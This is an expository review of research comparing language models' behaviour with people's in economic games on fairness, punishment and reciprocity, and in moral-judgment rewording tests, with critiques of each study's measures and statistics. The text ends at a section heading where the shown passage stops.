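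Part of this difference comes from the questions about feelings. A second study left those questions out, and both people and models punished less. The questions affected GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models more than they affected people, and affected o3-mini about as much. They also made the models more willing to punish slight inequality and less sensitive to the cost of punishing. The main comparison therefore exaggerates how much three of the four models differ from people who play the game without those questions.

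Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to guide their choices. A simpler explanation is that a model's own rating becomes part of the text it continues, and in human writing, people who have just said they are outraged usually act on it. They argue that their second study rules out an association learned from training text, but such an association would produce the same result, because asking for a rating adds the kind of text that would trigger it.

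The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like people than the other two did and responded more to the price. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well respond to cost and unfairness more gradually. The stakes were also unequal between people and models. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants, so even the most expensive punishment cost them less than a tenth of a yuan, but they still punished less when the price rose.

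### Models as proposers and responders

A model that punishes too readily as an observer might still accept almost any offer when its own money is at stake. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, tested six models in both roles of the ultimatum game. They varied the sum being split from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether its opponent was a person or another AI. They repeated most combinations 50 times. The prompts only described the opponent, and nobody played that role.

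As proposers, the models said how much they would offer. As responders, they named the lowest share they would accept, or that the user should accept. These are the averages over all the versions:

| Model | Share offered | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
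| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

People offer slightly more than 40% on average, and their most common offer is an even split. Llama 3.3's average is close to the human average, but only because it combines very different answers. In games with $10 to divide and an AI opponent, the model offered about 92% when playing for itself and advised a person to offer about 20%. A test of only the model's own choices would not reveal what it advises.

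Offers also depended on the opponent. When DeepSeek played for itself against a person, it offered about half regardless of the sum. Against another AI, its offers fell from 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. GPT-5 mini offered about 7% to an AI and 18% to a person. Gemma did the opposite, offering another AI half of $10 but a person only about 11%. Four of the six models were more generous to people overall, so this isn't a general feature of models either.

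GPT-5 mini's lowest acceptable share in the ultimatum game is effectively zero. The Tsimané also rejected none of the offers they received, but a responder that would accept any offer can't show the pattern Henrich and colleagues found in all 15 populations, where rejections fell as offers rose toward an equal split.

Asking a model for the minimum offer it would accept is also a weak test of rejection. The answer is a single cutoff, so it can't show how often the model would reject a given offer, and the model might still accept an actual offer below that cutoff.

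Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a human responder accepts 25% or more, and that an AI responder accepts any offer at or above the minimum the same model had named for itself. A proposer dividing $100 with a person therefore does best by offering $25 and keeping $75. Offering $50 gives up a third of that $75, and offering $10 gives up all of it because the person rejects the offer.

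The measure therefore combines two opposite mistakes, offering too much and offering too little. Llama 3.3, playing for itself against another AI, lost 96% of the possible payoff because it gave nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini lost 8% against another AI but 60% against a person, mainly because many of its offers were below the assumed 25%. When DeepSeek advised a person facing an AI, it lost 100% because it recommended offering around 10%, less than it would accept itself in the AI's position.

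The GPT-5 mini figure depends heavily on the 25% assumption. Many people accept less than that, so some of those low offers would have succeeded. But DeepSeek's answers are inconsistent regardless of how people behave, which suggests that the model did not work out what the responder would do before making an offer.

The models' written reasons suggest a similar problem, though they may not reflect how the models chose. Many of the generous answers treated rejection as the main danger and offered more to avoid it. Mistral advised one person to give an AI $9 out of $10. Some answers called the game "zero-sum", which is wrong because both players lose if the responder rejects, and some recommended "tit-for-tat" for a game with only one round. Araujo and Uhlig take the reasons as evidence that the models weren't copying published results. The models may not have copied particular numbers, but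 their misuse of these terms strongly suggests that they were reproducing game theory imperfectly.

Corazzini and colleagues estimated the two weights in the Fehr–Schmidt formula for Gemma-7B, an older and smaller relative of Gemma 3. They report a weight of 0.45 on envy (the dislike of having less than someone else), which is below the typical human range, and a weight of 0.54 on guilt (the dislike of having more), which is well above the human range of 0.2 to 0.3. The model therefore weighted guilt more than envy, whereas people usually do the reverse.

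The envy estimate is probably too high. The players split totals of 2 to 10 units in whole numbers, and the model accepted nearly any positive offer. Someone who accepts 1 unit out of 10 can have an envy weight of at most 0.125. With only 3 units to split, the lowest positive offer is a third of the total, so accepting it is weak evidence about envy. A lower estimate would strengthen the conclusion that Gemma-7B was generous as a proposer and hardly punished unfairness as a responder.

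### Averages and the spread around them

Recipients in the dictator game can't reject an offer, so a generous offer can't be a precaution against rejection. The Russian newspaper Российская газета (2026), in *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами*, reported on dictator-game experiments at the Higher School of Economics in Perm. The models gave 41–68% more than the usual human gift of 28–30%, which works out to about 40–50% of the total.

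In another version, the divider could also take money from the other player, and the models did so 29% less often than people. People generally become less generous when taking is an option. The newspaper's figures don't show whether models do too, which would be a more useful test of whether they reproduce the human disposition.

An average gift of 28% can also hide what people do. If 56 people out of 100 give half and 44 give nothing, the average is 28%, though nobody gives that amount. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts this kind of division. A dictator who gives $g$ out of 100, up to half, values the result at

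$$(100 - g) - \beta(100 - 2g) = 100(1-\beta) - (1 - 2\beta)g.$$

If the guilt weight is below 0.5, every point given away makes the dictator worse off, so the best gift is zero. If it is above 0.5, the best gift is half. No guilt weight makes 28% the best gift, so the formula can explain that average only as a mix of people who give nothing and people who give half. A language model that gives 28% every time would match the human average without resembling either group.

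*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports the typical answer and the spread of answers separately. It compares eight language models with ten decision models, a newer type of system that takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of text. The tests included the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games, and a game about risk.

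For the typical answer, the researchers drew one answer from the model and one from the human data, and calculated how often the model's answer was the more common one among people. For the spread, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the model's answers along the scale to match the human distribution. An invented dictator game shows how the two can disagree:

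| Who divides the money | Gives half | Gives nothing | Chance of having the more typical answer | Distance from people (0 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 24% | 0 |
| A model that always gives half | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0.20 |
| A model that varies as people do | 60% | 40% | 24% | 0 |

The model that always gives half beats real people at being typical, even though it misses two fifths of them.

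In the actual games, language models matched the typical human answer more closely, while the best decision models more closely matched the spread of answers. In 79 of 80 pairings between one of the four leading decision models and a language model, the decision model was significantly closer to the human distribution. These results average over seven roles in five games, so they don't show how well either kind of model reproduces fairness in particular.

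A spread of answers can also come from uncertainty. In a survey on household spending in the same study, most of the language models matched people's answers less closely than a baseline that gave every option equal probability. The leading decision models beat that baseline, so they must have captured something about which answers are common. But a probability of 40% for giving nothing doesn't show which people would do so, or whether the same people would reject fewer low offers.

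In another experiment by Saxena and colleagues, job applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one while the difference in pay varied. The share choosing the flexible job changed gradually with the pay difference, and the leading decision models reproduced this. The language models instead switched abruptly from one job to the other.

Asking one model the same question many times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking a crowd. One person might have a fixed threshold and switch abruptly when an offer crosses it, which may explain some of the sharp cutoffs in the fairness games. This doesn't fully explain the results in *Outraged AI*, where each model played as 1,017 different people and still changed its behavior abruptly at the first unequal split.

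### Sad and disgusted responders

A model could also show a human-like sense of fairness by responding to the same influences as people. Sad people reject more unfair offers than people in a neutral or happy mood, and disgust also increases rejections. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in several open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The models responded to every whole-dollar offer below half of the total, for totals from $5 to $15.

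The researchers induced emotions either by prompting the model to simulate a feeling or by steering its activations toward the emotion without mentioning it in the prompt. Most models rejected more offers under sadness and disgust, as people do. The clearest exception was the version of OLMo 3 without a reasoning stage. Sadness also made the models that reason before answering give more in the dictator game, which matches some human studies.

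But Tak and colleagues warn that the ultimatum game is so widely studied that the effects of emotion on play are probably well represented in the training data. A model told to act sad could be reproducing the finding that sad responders reject more offers. In other tasks, models given such prompts often used the emotion as a premise in their reasoning, and the effects were far larger than in people. A model told to feel even mild fear never gambled.

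Changing the model's activations is somewhat better evidence, because the prompt contains no emotion for the model to reason about. It doesn't rule out recall, though, since activations associated with sadness may also make the model more likely to produce what it has read about sad people.

Results from less familiar tasks make recall more plausible. Anger reduces people's support for welfare payments, but it increased support in many of these models. Emotional effects were also generally less stable in judgments about short stories than in the standard games. The researchers had reworded the stories to limit contamination, but they attribute the difference to the stories leaving more room for interpretation, which is also possible. A stronger test would induce sadness in a game with unfamiliar rules, such as Bin Tareaf's version that pays the responder for rejecting.

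The researchers also reported a single rejection rate for all unfair offers combined. Sadness could raise that rate by making a model stricter about very low offers, as an increase in envy would, or by making it reject every offer below half. Distinguishing these two effects would require the rejection rate at each offer level.

### Deciding for someone else

A model that accepts a 10% offer on a user's behalf departs from what many people would do, but the user might be glad to have the money. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied what people consider appropriate when a model makes such decisions for someone. Participants rated each possible choice from very inappropriate to very appropriate and could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating. The bonus rewarded them for reporting what they thought others approve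 of, which is how the researchers define a social norm.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated the appropriateness of different ways to divide £10 in the dictator game. They rated an even split the most appropriate, whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the eleven possible divisions, those giving away £0 to £7, as less appropriate when a model made them.

In the second study, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They rated rejections by a model acting for someone about the same as rejections by the person. For an offer of nothing, the model's rejection scored 0.106 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, but no difference was significant after the researchers corrected for testing eleven offers.

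People therefore don't seem to think it's inappropriate for a machine to punish unfairness. This weakens one possible defense of a model that accepts every offer, namely that people expect a tool to take whatever it can get. But it doesn't show that they want a model to reject unfair offers for them, since someone can think it's appropriate to turn down an insulting offer and still prefer to have the $10.

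Whether acceptance is a failure depends on what the model is used for. GPT-5 mini accepts almost any offer, so it fails to reproduce how people respond and would be a poor stand-in for them in a simulated negotiation. When an assistant acts for a user, accepting is a mistake only if that user would rather have rejected the offer. People differ on this even within one population, so the assistant would do better to ask the user than to rely on the average rejection rate.

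The evidence against too much generosity is stronger. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer that gave the other side more than half when a model made it than when a person did. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person the model represents. By that standard, Mistral's advice to give away $9 out of $10 would fail even if the other side accepted.

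## Repeated games and reputation: reciprocity

To test for direct reciprocity, researchers have models play the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for many rounds and show them what the partner did in each. A one-shot game can't test for it, because the players have no past treatment to repay.

*Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) describes tit-for-tat as cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. If the partner defects and then cooperates again, a tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation the round after the partner does. A player using grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but once the partner has defected, defects in every later round, even if the partner resumes cooperating.

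### The reciprocity index

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured direct reciprocity in 25 models with a simple index:

$$\text{index} = P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{partner just cooperated}) - P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{partner just defected}).$$

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected, so its index is 92.8 − 4.5 = 88.3. GPT-4o Mini responded less to its partners, with an index of 67.2 − 18.3 = 48.9. A tit-for-tat player scores 100. A player who always cooperates or always defects scores 0, because the index measures how much a player responds to its partner, regardless of how often it cooperates overall.

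### Twenty-five models from seven developers

The models played 38 games, for a total of 51,906 matches and 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public-goods game. The prompt gave the rules, the history so far and the number of rounds, usually ten. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the actions, and both the letters and their order varied at random.

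Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and "always defect", five times per pairing. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each. These are the results of the cooperation games for 11 of the 25 models:

| Model | Partners | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
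| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed strategies | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and fixed strategies | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed strategies | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 |
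| GPT-4o Mini | Models and fixed strategies | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.3 | Fixed strategies | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Models and fixed strategies | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and fixed strategies | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Models and fixed strategies | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

Like people, 24 of the 25 models cooperated more with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had just defected. Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite. GPT-5 Nano, one of the 24, defected almost regardless of what its partner did.

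Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. This seems right for Anthropic. Against the same fixed strategies, its four frontier models cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's and Google's frontier models ranged from 23.0% to 56.2%. But OpenAI's models overall ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so for these two companies, the developer doesn't predict much about how a model will play. Affonso supports the conclusion with averages and ranges, not a formal test.

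Cooperation also changed between generations, in both directions. In OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4.1, though, so the decline may be mostly limited to small models. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. In Google's Pro models, it fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

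The differences between developers also depend on the task. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and the strategies played each other. The neutral strategies from Claude 4.6, two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with their own kind between 88% and 100% of the time. Against aggressive strategies, their cooperation fell to between 2% and 63%, close to the rate at which the aggressive strategies cooperated with them, as something like tit-for-tat would. So a small OpenAI model can write a reciprocal strategy, even though GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano rarely played one.

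### Offers, trust and the last round

The models Affonso tested also played the ultimatum game. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, near the human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the trust games, scores on a 0-to-1 measure of trusting behavior ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. People typically send half of their endowment.

These comparisons are less exact than they appear because the human figures come largely from one-shot games, whereas the models generally played ten rounds with the same partner. A proposer who expects nine more rounds has a selfish reason to be generous. The 37% human cooperation rate that Affonso uses has the same problem, since it comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

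In the last round, a partner can no longer retaliate, and people usually cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, which Affonso interprets as cooperation for its own sake. But Opus also cooperated in 56% of ninth rounds, so it may have just kept responding to its partner's last move without considering that the game was ending. Affonso acknowledges that the design can't rule this out.

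### Whether a high index is human-like

People are not perfect reciprocators. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments and found roughly the same average behavior in all of them:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that a person cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | about 90% |
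| One cooperated and the other defected | about 30%, whichever role the person had |
| Both defected | about 10% |

So after a partner cooperates, the average person cooperates between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on what they did themselves. After a partner defects, the range is 10% to 30%. The index for the average person therefore can't exceed 90 − 10 = 80, and it will usually be lower. Suppose that out of 100 rounds, both players cooperated in 40, both defected in 40, and each defected alone in 10. The person would then cooperate after a partner's cooperation

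$$\frac{40 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.3}{50} = 78\%$$

of the time, and after a partner's defection

$$\frac{10 \times 0.3 + 40 \times 0.1}{50} = 14\%$$

of the time, for an index of 64.

Three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 80, so they responded to their partners more strictly than the average person would under any mix of histories. The clearest difference appeared when a partner had just defected. Twenty of the 25 models then cooperated less than 10% of the time, which is below the whole human range. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 18.3% of the time, which is within that range, so on this point it is the more human-like of the two worked examples despite its weaker reciprocity.

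The comparison isn't exact because the human experiments ended at random, while the models' games had a known number of rounds. People, too, would probably forgive less as a known ending approached. The human averages also combine different kinds of people. Backhaus and Breitmoser distinguish habitual defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators, so a model that matched the average exactly might not behave like any of them.

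For *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated games for money in a laboratory, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. In the version without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation nearly every time, while people did so in 50% to 65% of games. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases. GPT-5.2 then almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about six out of ten cases it kept defecting until the game ended. People retaliated in 32% to 72% of cases, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds.

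Anwar and Georgalos conclude that GPT-5.2 punishes for longer than people do, but a tit-for-tat player would look much the same when facing someone who keeps defecting. They estimate that GPT-5.2 plays tit-for-tat 90% of the time in this version and that 40% of the people always defect. The human figures must also come mostly from versions with chat, because without chat GPT-5.2 almost never defected first, so people had little to retaliate against.

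People may also reciprocate less with a machine than with each other. When players could chat before every round, the researchers estimated that 40% of people used tit-for-tat with a human partner. With GPT-5.2 as the partner, they estimated that none did and that 40% cooperated unconditionally. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies look identical until someone defects, which rarely happened. Still, play between people is probably the better human baseline for comparison with models.

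### Earlier models, and whether the future matters

The unforgiving pattern appeared at least as early as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Akata and colleagues found in a 2025 article that once a partner defected, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even if the partner went back to cooperating, a strategy known as grim trigger. Other models of that period were more lenient. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against partners who cooperated at random with a set probability. All three models rarely defected first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also cooperated more than people typically do and tended to keep cooperating after occasional defections.

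People respond to a partner's last move, but they also cooperate more when the game is likely to continue, because they have more future cooperation to lose. Anwar and Georgalos report that the likelihood of continuation is the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games, and that GPT-4 did not respond to it in Akata and colleagues' experiments.

Changing partners every round is an even simpler test because it removes the possibility of repayment. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (2022), Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues had people play long games with either the same partner throughout or a new anonymous one each round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) ran similar games with five small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. People with changing partners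 cooperated 28.5% of the time. Several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, even though the prompt told them their opponent would change. Their cooperation therefore can't be mainly a response to the prospect of repayment, and it may be a general habit of choosing the friendlier option.

### How partners and games change the index

The index can depend heavily on how often a model's partners cooperate, even though it subtracts one rate from another. For example, a grim-trigger player can score 25 in one ten-round game and 100 in another while following the same strategy. In the first game, the partner defects only in round three. The player cooperates after two of the partner's first eight cooperative moves and defects after the partner's one defection, so its index is 25. In the second game, the partner defects from round three onward. The player cooperates after both of the partner's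 cooperative moves and after none of the defections, so its index is 100.

This example also shows a problem with Affonso's label for the Gemini 3 models. Affonso calls them "grudge-holders" because they cooperated after a defection less than 3% of the time, but a tit-for-tat player never cooperates right after a defection either. A grudge appears only when the partner returns to cooperation. It then lowers the rate of cooperating with cooperators, but so do other factors that this rate can't separate from a grudge.

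Pooling different games can produce a high index without any reciprocity. Suppose a model plays a mild game and a harsh one equally often, cooperating 90% of the time in the mild game and 10% in the harsh one whatever its partner does, and its partners do the same. Since 90% of the partners' cooperation comes from the mild game, the model cooperates 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the time after a partner cooperates, but only 18% of the time after a partner defects. Its index is 64, although it never responds to its partners. Affonso pooled all ten cooperation games, which gave players quite different reasons to cooperate, so the indexes are probably too high for some models that played each other. Calculating a separate index for each game would avoid this.

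Differences between partners also distort the overall cooperation rates. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds before its choices, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 50%, because Haiku also played models such as GPT-5 Nano. If Opus kept its two conditional rates but its partners cooperated half the time, it would cooperate in about 49% of rounds after the first, instead of 68%. Haiku's rate is 37%. Partners could therefore account for more than half of the gap between the two models. This calculation overcorrects somewhat, because tit-for-tat partners cooperate more with a model that cooperates, so Opus's partners cooperated more partly because Opus did.

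Affonso planned versions with different cover stories, stated goals and personalities, but did not run them at scale. The random letters rule out a preference for a particular label, but they don't show whether a model would still reciprocate in a game it didn't recognize as a prisoner's dilemma.

### How reputation works

Indirect reciprocity means treating others according to how they are known to have treated third parties. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, cite laboratory experiments in which people were more inclined to help those who had helped others. Indirect reciprocity requires observers to have a rule for turning the behavior they see into reputations.

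Researchers call such a rule a social norm, and it can be written as a small table. A donor either gives up something to help a recipient or refuses, and the recipient already has a good or bad reputation. The norm assigns the donor a new reputation in each of the four cases.

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
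| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose Ada refuses to help Ben, who has a good reputation. Under all four norms, Ada's reputation becomes bad. Carla meets Ada next and refuses to help her. Image scoring considers only the action, so Carla's reputation becomes bad too, even though she was punishing a free rider, and the next person has a reason to refuse her. Under stern judging, Carla keeps her good reputation because Ada deserved the punishment, and Carla would have lost it by helping her.

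### The norms of 21 models

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, filled in this table using judgments from 21 models. Each of 43,200 prompts described a donor who gave or refused someone help, such as money or food, and stated the model's existing opinion of the recipient. The model then judged the donor good or bad. The names and topics varied across prompts, and the value for each of the four cases was the share of "good" verdicts.

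When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. When the recipient was bad, most models still approved of helping but differed on whether refusing was acceptable, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions usually moved toward simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Most models' judgments also changed somewhat with the names and more strongly with the topic.

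The researchers simulated a population of 100 to test whether these norms could sustain cooperation. Each member either always helped, never helped or helped only people with a good reputation, and members tended to copy more successful strategies. Recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and errors were rare. When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, the cooperation rate was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most models' norms led to cooperation rates between 50% and 75%.

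The ranking changed when members kept private opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's norm, which ranked first when reputations were shared, produced almost no cooperation. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about Ada will also disagree about whether Carla was right to refuse her. Image scoring avoids this because it depends only on the action, which both observers saw. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm was close to image scoring and sustained moderate cooperation in both conditions.

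Pires and colleagues then told the models in the prompt that their verdicts could affect others' choices and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. These instructions moved all the models they tested toward image scoring. Asking the models to imagine being the donor had inconsistent effects, making Phi-4 more lenient about refusals and Llama 3.1 8B harsher on people who helped bad recipients.

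### Groups of three

In a group, one person's contribution can benefit both a good and a bad partner. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the table to a three-player public-goods game. A verdict depends on the player's own reputation (two possibilities), how many of the other two players are good (three) and the action (two), so the table has twelve entries and there are $2^{12} = 4096$ possible norms.

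Wei and colleagues looked for norms under which a cooperative strategy resists invasion by any other. The most robust ones, which they summarize as "all good, help; one bad, halt", share five entries. Four of these require players to contribute when both partners are good, whatever their own reputation, and assign a good reputation for contributing and a bad one for refusing. Under the fifth, a good player who refuses when exactly one partner is bad stays good. The other seven entries can take either value, which leaves $2^7 = 128$ norms.

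GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged every case 50 times, with the two actions neutrally labeled X and Y. When the prompt described only the game and the reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in almost every case, which is close to image scoring.

Two longer prompts partly changed this. One described features that successful norms share in two-player games. The other told the models the goal was to sustain cooperation while resisting free riders, and that refusing could sometimes be acceptable. With either prompt, the models approved less often of helping bad partners and more often of refusing them, mainly when both partners were bad. When only one partner was bad, they approved of refusing in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues consider the models too forgiving to prevent exploitation.

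That is a criticism of the norm's stability, and it doesn't show that the models differ from people. Neither study compared the models' verdicts with human verdicts on the same cases, and both measured how models judge behavior rather than how they play. In Affonso's games, most models hardly ever cooperated with a partner who had just defected, a kind of refusal that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly disapproved of as observers. This may not be a real inconsistency, because the studies used different models and games, but a model's verdicts about punishment can't replace observations of how it plays.

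Vallinder and Hughes had twelve agents, all running on the same model, take turns as donor and recipient for twelve rounds. A recipient got twice what the donor gave up, and donors could see how the recipient had behaved. No agent met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity was impossible. The richer half of the agents then survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. After ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned considerably more than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had earned more than those on GPT-4o. Claude's agents developed strategies that took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved, and they earned still more when they could pay to punish. GPT-4o's agents became increasingly distrustful. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

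High earnings alone don't establish indirect reciprocity, since agents that gave to everyone would earn just as much. The strategies Claude's agents wrote are better evidence. The prompt told the models to maximize their resources, so the experiment partly tests whether a model can work out that a good reputation will bring it more resources. All three models are from 2024.

### Agents with real partners

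Agents that trade with each other or answer each other's posts could provide evidence from outside these games, but ordinary records of their behavior may not isolate reciprocity. In a 2025 study of shopping agents by Allouah and colleagues, which Affonso cites, one fitness tracker won 45% of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping and 6% when GPT-5.1 did. The choice of model therefore matters commercially, but this result isn't evidence about reciprocity, because the agents weren't responding to an earlier favor.

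A trading record showing only that agents return to reliable partners would not be enough to establish reciprocity, because reliable partners may also offer better prices, and an agent that cared only about price would return to them too. To isolate direct reciprocity, researchers would need to compare how an agent treats two partners who make it the same offer, one of whom kept an earlier agreement with it while the other broke one. The partners' histories must also not help predict whether the new deal will go through. To test for indirect reciprocity, the earlier agreements would have to be with someone other than the agent.

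## Tests that change the wording, the layout or the payoffs

A model trained on descriptions of an experiment can give the same answer as people without having the disposition that led them to it. Researchers can check for this by changing a few words of the question, laying out the same rules differently, or changing the payoffs so that the published choice is no longer advantageous.

### Similar words, different meaning

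Most rewording tests change a question's words but keep its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning and kept most of the words. They took 30 short moral scenarios from a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, which had used GPT-3.5, and changed a word or two in each so that it described a different act. Traps for stray cats became traps for rats, and a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to free rightfully convicted prisoners.

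The researchers then collected new ratings from 374 people in the United States, randomly assigning each to either the original or the reworded scenarios. Each person rated every act from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models got the same instructions, including a warning that some of the acts would seem strange, and rated everything ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained further to answer psychological questions as people do.

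| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People gave the campaign for wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 and the one for rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35. GPT-4o-mini gave them 3.86 and 3.81.

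The drop in correlation makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. People rated all the original scenarios as fairly good or fairly bad, so a rater who could only tell good from bad would still correlate almost perfectly with them. Most of the reworded scenarios landed nearer the middle of the scale, where small disagreements lower the correlation more. The average change in rating doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the two OpenAI models' ratings hardly changed with the new meaning. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed about half as much as people's did, and often in different scenarios.

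A high correlation can also hide large errors. A model that doubled every human rating would have a correlation of exactly 1 with those ratings but would match them only for neutral acts, which are rated zero. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the ratings of two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, correlated highly with those of 940 people, but clearly missed the human average in 52 of 60 situations.

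Dillion and other colleagues have since objected, in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, that many of the reworded scenarios make no sense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. They assembled a larger set, with 72 original and 72 reworded scenarios, in which the rewording changed how much an act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the affected person was, or whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 Americans rated the acts, and participants also rated how confusing the scenarios were. Models agreed more closely with people on scenarios that people found clear.

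This objection explains some of the gap, but it can't explain the result for the sentence about prisoners, which isn't confusing. People don't always read closely either. They gave a positive average rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, which suggests that many missed the changed word.

Models' moral verdicts can also change when the same events are described differently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a shift in perspective changed 21–27% of four models' verdicts, while wording that pushed toward a particular verdict changed 9–12%. People may also judge a quarrel differently depending on who describes it, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a departure from human behavior.

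### SILICA: five games under many conditions

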